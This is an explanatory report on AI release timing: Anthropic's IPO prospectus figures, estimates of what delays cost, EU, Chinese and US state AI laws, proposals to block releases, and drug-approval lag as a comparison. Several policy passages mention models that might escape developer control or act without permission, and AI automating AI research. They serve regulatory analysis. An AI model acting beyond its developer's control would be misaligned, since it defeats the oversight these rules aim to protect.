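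Anthropic published a draft prospectus on 26 October 2026, before it first sold shares to the public. Drawing on that document, the Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that customers who pay by usage brought in 83% of the company's revenue in the first half of the year. Most of the rest came from subscriptions. Subscribers who use a model heavily cost the company more without paying more, so before launching a model, the company has to estimate how much people will use it and set a price or usage limit to match.

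Before release, support staff need to learn the product, and lawyers have to settle what customers may do with it and how long the company keeps their data. These terms can affect sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists data retention for Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026.

### GPT-4's seven months

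OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. The company said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and "iteration". Much of this repeated improvement makes a model both safer and easier to sell, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell exactly how much of the seven months went to safety and how much to commercial preparation.

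Some people were using GPT-4 before its official release. Microsoft had put it into its Bing search engine in February, without naming the model, and gave access to people from a waiting list.

OpenAI also launched GPT-4 without enough computing capacity. It told paying ChatGPT subscribers to expect severe shortages and limited how many messages they could send every few hours. Software developers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI didn't open access to all its paying developers until July. A company that is short of computers can therefore ration a product instead of delaying its launch, although customers who can't get access may see little difference from a delay.

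### Reasons to wait

Rationing works less well if the product costs more than people will pay. AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, showed its Picturephone, a telephone with a screen and camera, at the New York World's Fair in 1964. For the next six years the public could make video calls only from special booths in three cities, at a price of at least $16 for three minutes. AT&T began selling the service to offices in Pittsburgh in 1970, at $160 a month, well over $1,000 in today's money. The service attracted only a few hundred subscribers, and AT&T gave it up later in the decade.

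The main difficulty with AT&T's video telephone was that a video call took up more line capacity than a hundred voice calls. Waiting makes sense if costs are falling quickly, as they are in AI. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, does a task for about 40% less than Opus 5, partly because the company lowered the price and partly because the model is more efficient. AT&T's costs did not fall nearly enough in six years, and a video telephone was of little use anyway while hardly anyone else had one.

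AI companies also worry about distillation, in which rivals train their models on a new model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) attributes this revenue mainly to distillation, while Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) says only that distillation probably accounts for some of it. Anthropic has a reason to keep its best model from these customers, since some of them copy its work, but the revenue gives it less reason to cut off their access to its other models.

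A company may also earn more by using a model than by selling it. Anthropic uses a single pool of computers for training, research and serving customers, and describes itself as "compute-constrained", meaning that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.4 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.9 billion went on training, research and internal use.

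Anthropic's internal use of its models seems to be valuable. In September 2026, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. According to an opinion piece on Tech Trenches, the evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic that autumn and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (a rough estimate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times). METR found that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

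### Whether companies will stop selling their best models

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from universities or leading AI companies, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They asked whether companies would sell models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers.

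The researchers who expected internal use mostly thought that companies would want to protect their lead or would be short of computing power. One argued that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Others countered that AI companies need revenue and have to satisfy their investors. Several expected the government to step in if a company kept such a model to itself. A company could also compromise by selling a weaker version and keeping the full model.

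Twenty people are too few to show what most AI researchers think. Even if they were a random sample, the true share expecting internal use could plausibly be from about 27% to 73%. The lead of ten to four is also weak evidence, because if opinion were evenly divided, 14 clear answers would split at least that unevenly about 18% of the time.

The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through earlier participants, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Their abstract gives a higher count for a looser prediction, in which 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. The reasons participants gave are more useful than the counts. Competitive advantage came up in 12 separate interviews, so it is probably a common consideration among researchers,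 though most researchers don't decide what their company sells.

By late 2026 the companies were both using their models themselves and selling them. Anthropic used Claude to write most of its code and sold Claude to other programmers, including those at rival companies. This counts against the prediction that companies would stop selling such models, but it is compatible with a milder version, in which a company's own researchers get each new model weeks or months before anyone else.

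### Reasons to hurry

Training a model costs the same whether the model goes on sale in March or in June, but the developer is under pressure to release it quickly because it has only a short time to earn the money back. In the third quarter of 2026, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months. OnlyCFO argues that training should therefore count as close to a running cost, whereas an ordinary software company can sell what it has built for years.

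Open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that waits six weeks to release a model could use up more than a third of that lead. It would lose less if rivals were learning from its released models, because they would have to wait too. Prices are also falling. OpenAI reduced its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

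Anthropic's contracts for computing power and related infrastructure could total $807 billion, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). It must pay for the contracts it can't cancel whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of its customers are committed for much less time. Delaying a release therefore reduces the company's income without reducing most of these bills, although researchers can use the computers in the meantime.

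Investors add to the pressure. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. Growth slowed from about 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and estimates of the company's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares ten days later.

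Tech Trenches describes a pattern in such dates but acknowledges that it can't prove anyone planned them. Anthropic had also launched models on 1 and 22 September, and a company that releases something every few weeks will often have a release near a financial event by chance.

### What a week of delay costs

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The company also warned that these measures could cost revenue. A rough calculation shows how large the loss of revenue might be if the company held a finished model back. It starts from the revenue for the third quarter, and the next two figures are invented:

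- Anthropic earns $16.8 billion in 13 weeks, or about $1.29 billion a week.
- The new model would account for 40% of that revenue, or $517 million a week.
- Customers would have spent 70% of this money on Anthropic's older models anyway.

The company then forgoes the other 30%, or about $155 million for each week of delay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, which would leave about $102 million. The result depends heavily on how many customers would have made do with an older model:

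| Spending that would have gone to older models anyway | Revenue forgone per week | Left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $258 million | $171 million |
| 70% | $155 million | $102 million |
| 90% | $52 million | $34 million |

Delaying its newest models would cost Anthropic less than $1.03 billion a week, which is about 80% of its revenue, because many customers who move to a new model would otherwise have kept paying for an older one. The loss grows if the delay lasts long enough for them to switch to a rival.

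The calculation also assumes that a successor replaces the model on a fixed date, so a week's delay removes a week of sales. If sales build up gradually, the delay in effect removes a week near the end, when the model earns the most. If the successor is also delayed by a week, the company receives much of the money later rather than losing it.

Spare capacity matters even more. If customers already want more than Anthropic can supply, a new model brings in extra money only if they pay more per hour of computing. Holding back the model may then cost much less than it appears to, because the forgone revenue could be close to zero.

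At $155 million a week, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic $930 million in revenue. The company could afford this, since it had about $132 billion in cash and investments at the end of June, but its managers might still dislike explaining the delay to shareholders.

### Commercial delays presented as safety delays

A company that lacks the computing power to serve a model can instead cite safety as its reason for delaying release. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. But the company says it has consistently been short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve everyone who wanted the model anyway. Both reasons can be real, though the company would obviously rather cite safety than a shortage.

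A company may also describe a delay differently to different audiences. Anthropic described the postponement of its next training run to investors as a risk. A month later, after its shares had listed, it described the postponement to the public as part of a responsible policy. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. It still believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. thezvi thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Investors may like to hear that demand exceeds supply, so a company could also blame a shortage of computers for a delay caused by a safety problem.

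A commercial motive would be easier to spot if the company had named a measurable condition for release in advance, such as the share of harmful requests its classifiers must block. The company would then have to give another reason for waiting once it met the condition, and its safety reason would look doubtful if it released the model without meeting the condition or explaining the change.

The company's internal use of the model can also be revealing, depending on the danger it has cited. It can reasonably let its own staff keep using the model if it fears misuse by criminals, but unrestricted internal use is much harder to defend if it fears that the model will act without permission.

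The most useful records would show when new computers became available to Anthropic and how it used them. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between research and customers, but the prospectus gives some delivery dates. The company expected the full capacity from its contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in December 2026. At the end of November, it was holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse classifiers improved. If it released them soon after the computers arrived, with the classifiers unchanged, a shortage of computing would be the more likely explanation for the wait. If the classifiers had also improved a great deal by then, the dates alone would not show which had caused the wait.

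## What the law requires before an AI model is released

The European Union and the American states with frontier AI laws do not require official approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model. China requires approval if the model will serve the public. Several proposals in the United States would let the government block a release, and some would also cover training and internal use.

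### Approval, filing and liability

Under prior approval, a developer may not release its product until an authority agrees. The review determines the release date unless something else takes longer, and an official who is slow to answer delays the release.

Under a duty to notify or document, the developer must file certain papers by a deadline but doesn't need a reply. Staff can write most of the papers while testing continues, so the duty delays the release only if the papers or the work they describe aren't ready.

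Liability and powers of withdrawal apply after release and set no earliest release date, though a company that fears a lawsuit may test for longer. In October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft law to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026). Such a law could delay releases even if it didn't regulate them directly.

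Giving an authority the power to block a release is similar to requiring its approval, except that if the authority is slow, the product goes on sale instead of waiting for a decision.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Since large training runs take months, the developer will often have to give notice well before release.

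The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the law. Its safety and security chapter requires two main documents. In the first, a framework, the company explains how it handles risk in general. It must give the Commission's AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. In the second, a Model Report, the company explains why the risks of one model are acceptable. This report is due by the time the company releases the model, but a company that acts in good faith and can't finish in time may send an interim report, then the full one up to 15 business days after release.

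The filing itself adds almost no delay to a release. The testing needed for it can add more, since 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did, still has to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a risk. Developers can choose when to launch a model, but the Commission can later restrict its availability in the European market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

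The Code gives companies between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. The Act is less clear about which incidents count. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. If so, the Commission may lack the evidence it needs to use its power of withdrawal.

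### China's filing system

China's filing procedure works in practice as prior approval. Under the Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company needs a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which checks the application and passes it to the national office. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

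A technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks for the assessment. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The forbidden content includes political material, such as attacks on the socialist system, so part of the delay is due to censorship.

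CAC had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and more than 600 by November 2025. Apps that only call a model already on the list go through a simpler registration. The system can handle many applications, but CAC lists only the successful ones, so the counts leave out companies that failed or gave up. The measures set no deadline for the review, and lawyers commonly tell applicants to allow several months.

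Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August. It was among the first services approved under China's generative AI measures, which had taken effect only 16 days earlier, so much of the wait was for the government to finish its rules.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at its release, but no official has to read the report before the model goes on sale. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

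The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the law probably works more through publicity than through fines.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency laws. Anthropic supported all three.

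A developer with its documents ready can comply with laws like these without delaying its launch, but the documents may not tell outsiders much. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect one version for the law and another "for real". A separate legal document isn't necessarily an evasion, but a less careful company could write one that satisfies the law and then ignore what it wrote.

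### Two meanings of regulatory lag

"Regulatory lag" can mean either the time a regulator takes to decide on a product or the time the law takes to catch up with the technology. Baidu waited through both with Ernie Bot.

The AI Act is an example of law trailing technology. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, it had no rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those after ChatGPT appeared, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

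Congress has been slow too. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte was still hoping in September for a November hearing on the frontier safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, and called the process "frustratingly slow".

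Some of the delay in regulating AI may have been useful. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so an early law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the evidence was clear enough to justify binding rules, and he worried that the first government actions were at least a year behind the technology.

The remedies for the two kinds of lag can conflict. More staff or a statutory deadline would speed up a regulator's decisions. Congress could catch up with the technology by legislating quickly, but a hurried law is more likely to be vague, which may leave companies waiting for officials to explain it. One compromise is a law that expires. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the June draft's audit and transparency duties would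 lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them.

A vague rule can delay a launch even if no regulator has blocked it. Suppose a product would earn $5 million a week in Europe, and the regulator will publish guidance in ten weeks. The company's lawyers see a 10% chance that launching now would break the rule, which would cost $1 billion in fines and redesign. Waiting costs $50 million, while launching has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company waits. Publishing the guidance today could bring the launch forward by ten weeks. If the lawyers put the chance at 2%, the expected cost would be $20 million and the company would launch without waiting.

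### Products that reached Europe late

Several companies have launched products in the EU months after launching them elsewhere:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Gap | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, a chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator |
| Threads, Meta's social network | 5 July 2023 | 14 December 2023 | 162 days | Uncertainty about new EU law |
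| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | European regulation, especially of training data |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 154 days | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act |
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days | No particular law |
| Live translation with Apple's AirPods | 15 September 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 88 days | Extra engineering for the Digital Markets Act |

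The companies mostly attributed these delays to privacy law or to the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open some of their features to competitors. They did not give the AI Act as the main reason for any delay. Fines under the Digital Markets Act can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so companies have good reason to be cautious.

Bard came closest to being refused release. The Irish Data Protection Commission said in June 2023 that Google had not yet given it the privacy assessment it wanted, and Google postponed the launch. The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta held back its Meta AI assistant, saying it would be second-rate without that material.

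The Mac release supports Apple's explanation that the Digital Markets Act delayed Apple Intelligence on the iPhone in Europe. The Act's special duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024, five months before they got it on an iPhone. If privacy law or the AI Act had been the obstacle, Apple would presumably have held back both. However, Apple had an interest in blaming the Digital Markets Act, which it publicly asked the EU to repeal in September 2025, and the comparison doesn't show that the delay had to last five months.

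The AI Act and the Digital Markets Act are unlikely to be the only reason OpenAI withheld Sora from the EU, because it also withheld Sora from Britain and Switzerland, where neither law applies. In January 2026 the company again left out the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland when it began offering ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' medical records. Privacy law is a plausible reason for that decision, because all three give health data extra protection.

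OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's filing duties took effect. This suggests that the duties need not delay a model's release. But the Commission couldn't yet impose fines, so a launch under full enforcement would be a better test.

### Proposals for a power to block releases

In his June essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block or reverse their release. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

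In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was privately showing to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

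Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically review developers and their models. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* adds that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

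Amodei went further in his second essay on pacing the frontier, published on 30 November. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants developers to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Under his proposal, authorities could stop training, internal use or public release if the risk to society were unacceptable. They could also stop a model that failed the safety standard for its level of capability.

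| | June essay | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private organisations | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A government agency or authorised third parties |
| Reason to block | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from any of three sources | Unacceptable risk to society, or failure to meet a safety standard |
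| Who blocks | The government | A federal judge, at the department's request | The authorities, under clear procedures |

The October list omits automated research, although the November essay treats it as dangerous enough to need a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. But in November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He may have changed his mind after the criticism of the draft, or the draft may have been what Anthropic thought Congress would accept.

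In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senate negotiators also discussed a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

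The Senate draft and parts of the House package would override state AI laws. Such an override has probably become harder to pass, because Democrats, who have largely resisted weakening state safeguards, won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

These bills would mostly let a model go on sale unless someone stopped it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a true licence. He starts from duties that governments had already begun to impose, such as notifying them of large training runs and sharing test results. Regulators could later require developers to assess the risks before training a model, and eventually to get approval to train it. After training, regulators would use independent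 tests to decide whether to authorise the release. If the evidence was too weak, they could demand more tests, better safeguards or further training.

Belfield would enforce this through computer chips, which frontier companies need in huge numbers and could lose access to if they refused oversight. He thinks the burden would be small because only a few companies can afford a frontier training run, and only once or twice a year. By late 2026, releases were far more frequent. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each had needed a 30-day review, the regulator would have been reviewing several at once. A licensing law would have to specify which updates need a new licence, or small improvements would be delayed as long as new models.

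### Incumbents, free speech and arbitrary officials

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulation for firms with "armies of lawyers" lets those firms write the rules and shut out newcomers. The usual reply is that small companies are exempt. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework covers developers of very large models only if their annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion.

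That exemption resolves most of the objection for start-ups, but less of it for a company that has just crossed the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but about 0.03% of the $33 billion Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. Congress could reduce the difference by charging the largest developers for the testing. Because Anthropic wrote a bill that would regulate Anthropic, legislators also have good reason to check the bill's thresholds with people outside the industry.

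Requiring a licence to publish can be challenged as censorship, as Daniel Bernstein argued about his encryption program. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that stop speech in advance. But in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. The same distinction could support a rule about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not one about the opinions in its answers, so much of China's standard would probably fail in an American court.

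The Supreme Court has also set procedural limits. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film licensing, it held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court quickly and prove the case there. The October draft is similar in that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge. Belfield's licence would be more open to challenge because the developer could not release anything until the regulator agreed.

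Le Pogam also objects that Amodei proposes to control AI without explaining how to control the officials who could shut it down. The government showed that this danger is real in June, when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 without publishing a standard or its evidence. In his essay that month, Amodei did ask for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The draft bill tries to provide that protection by involving a judge, keeping the list of dangers short and barring other agencies from acting.

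These protections also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The government could still act on a foreseeable risk, but it would have to convince a judge that an unprecedented harm was imminent. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking the Senate to go further and require binding government standards and independent audits. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

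The kind of release partly determines how much protection officials need from delay and how much developers need from officials. A judge can suspend a hosted model a week after launch and prevent most of the later harm, but an order to withdraw published weights comes too late. The case for requiring prior approval is therefore stronger when a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model than when it sells the same model as a hosted service.

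## What approval delays cost and prevent in medicine and aviation

For decades, medicines and airliners have needed official approval before release. Researchers have measured the harms and benefits of delay better for medicines, because a drug often reaches one country years before another and they can compare the two.

### From the first trial to a decision

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The company first tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA a plan for trials on people. The trials may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. In phase 1, a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it to give a first indication of whether it works. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo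 or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The three phases commonly take six years or more, and about nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market.

The company then applies for approval. The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the FDA takes 60 days to check that the application is complete. It then aims to decide within ten months, or six if the drug could significantly improve on existing treatments. The European Medicines Agency has up to 210 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. In 2025 the FDA announced a scheme to decide on a few selected drugs in one to two months.

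Review mostly happens after trials, so a faster review brings the release forward. But halving a ten-month review saves only five months in a process that takes many years.

### The American drug lag

Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug, and could do so only if the company had not shown that the drug was safe. The law changed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. Congress still strengthened the law by requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and by removing the FDA's time limit.

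Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the 1962 amendments to US drug law reduced the number of new drugs. He fitted a model to data on drug introductions from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict the years that followed. The model predicted about 41 drugs a year with new active ingredients, but companies introduced only about 16.

Peltzman valued the missing drugs by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. One year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million after it. The $42 million loss would recur every year, because a useful drug stays useful. At a 10% discount rate, that permanent loss has a present value of $42 million ÷ 0.10 = $420 million, or about 8% of annual drug sales.

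The law also saved people money by keeping useless drugs off the market, but Peltzman estimated the waste on such drugs at only $0.4 million in the first year. He reasoned that if many of the earlier drugs had been useless, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, yet the drugs' average market share hardly changed in their first four years. He concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

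That reasoning depends on doctors learning from experience whether a drug works, which they often can't do because many patients get better anyway. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products it had approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged 1,051 of them ineffective, so Peltzman probably greatly underestimated the waste. He also left safety out of his calculation and warned readers to treat his estimates as orders of magnitude. The fall in new drugs is harder to dismiss, although thalidomide might have made companies more cautious even without a new law.

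In the 1960s, Britain reviewed the safety of new drugs but did not yet require the same proof that they worked as the United States did. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that from 1962 to 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. According to Econlib, Wardell estimated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sleeping pills because nitrazepam reached the United States five years later than Britain. Britain suffered more harm from side effects, as one would expect with more new drugs on sale.

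The gap later narrowed but did not close. Between 1977 and 1987, 70 new drugs were available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States, according to *The drug lag*. The average American delay was 1.9 years in both halves of that period. British patients got new respiratory drugs 5.1 years earlier, but new drugs against infections only 0.8 years earlier. Companies may have caused part of the lag by choosing to apply in Britain first. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a review of studies from several countries, reports long delays in Sweden and Norway too, so the FDA wasn't unusually slow by every comparison.

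### Companies pay for faster reviews

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines for most of its decisions. It used the money to hire more reviewers. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Faster reviews gave patients new drugs sooner and gave companies longer to sell them before the patents ran out. Philipson and Sun, summarising work with the economist Ernst Berndt and others, estimated the combined gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the harm from less safe drugs at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. By their estimates, the benefits of faster reviews outweighed the harm.

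The result depends heavily on one drug. Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. The economists counted 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, using reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA. Such reports miss most cases. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues used the medical records of patients in California to estimate that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people.

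The economists assumed that each victim lost 16.2 years of life, and their lower value for a year of life was $100,000. At those values, the loss from 39,000 deaths is roughly $63 billion, twice the highest estimate of the gain from all the faster reviews. Heavily discounting the later years reduces the loss to about $32 billion, still slightly more than that estimate.

The FDA disputed Graham's estimate, and nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market. The clearest trial evidence of the danger came in 2000, a year after approval. Merck kept selling the drug for another four years, so acting faster on that evidence might have saved more people than a longer review.

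The FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, only 21 days after Pfizer applied. The trial had about 44,000 participants, and Pfizer saved time by manufacturing doses before it knew the results. *Peltzman Revisited* concludes that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year had "unprecedented net benefits" for both health and the wider economy.

### Harms that trials miss

Most of the trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 1,000 people who take it in a trial will suffer that harm (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it harms one in 10,000, the chance is about 90%.

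Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 and found that 32% had a significant safety event after approval (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017). The 123 events comprised three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings, which are the FDA's most prominent kind, and 59 other safety communications (Brennan, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, 2017). The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years (Medical Xpress, *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval*, 2017).

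The FDA may still have been right to approve a drug that later needed a warning. Only three of the 222 left the market for safety reasons, and doctors could keep prescribing the others with more care. To find many of these problems before approval, companies would have had to run much longer trials, and patients would have waited years for drugs that were mostly worth having.

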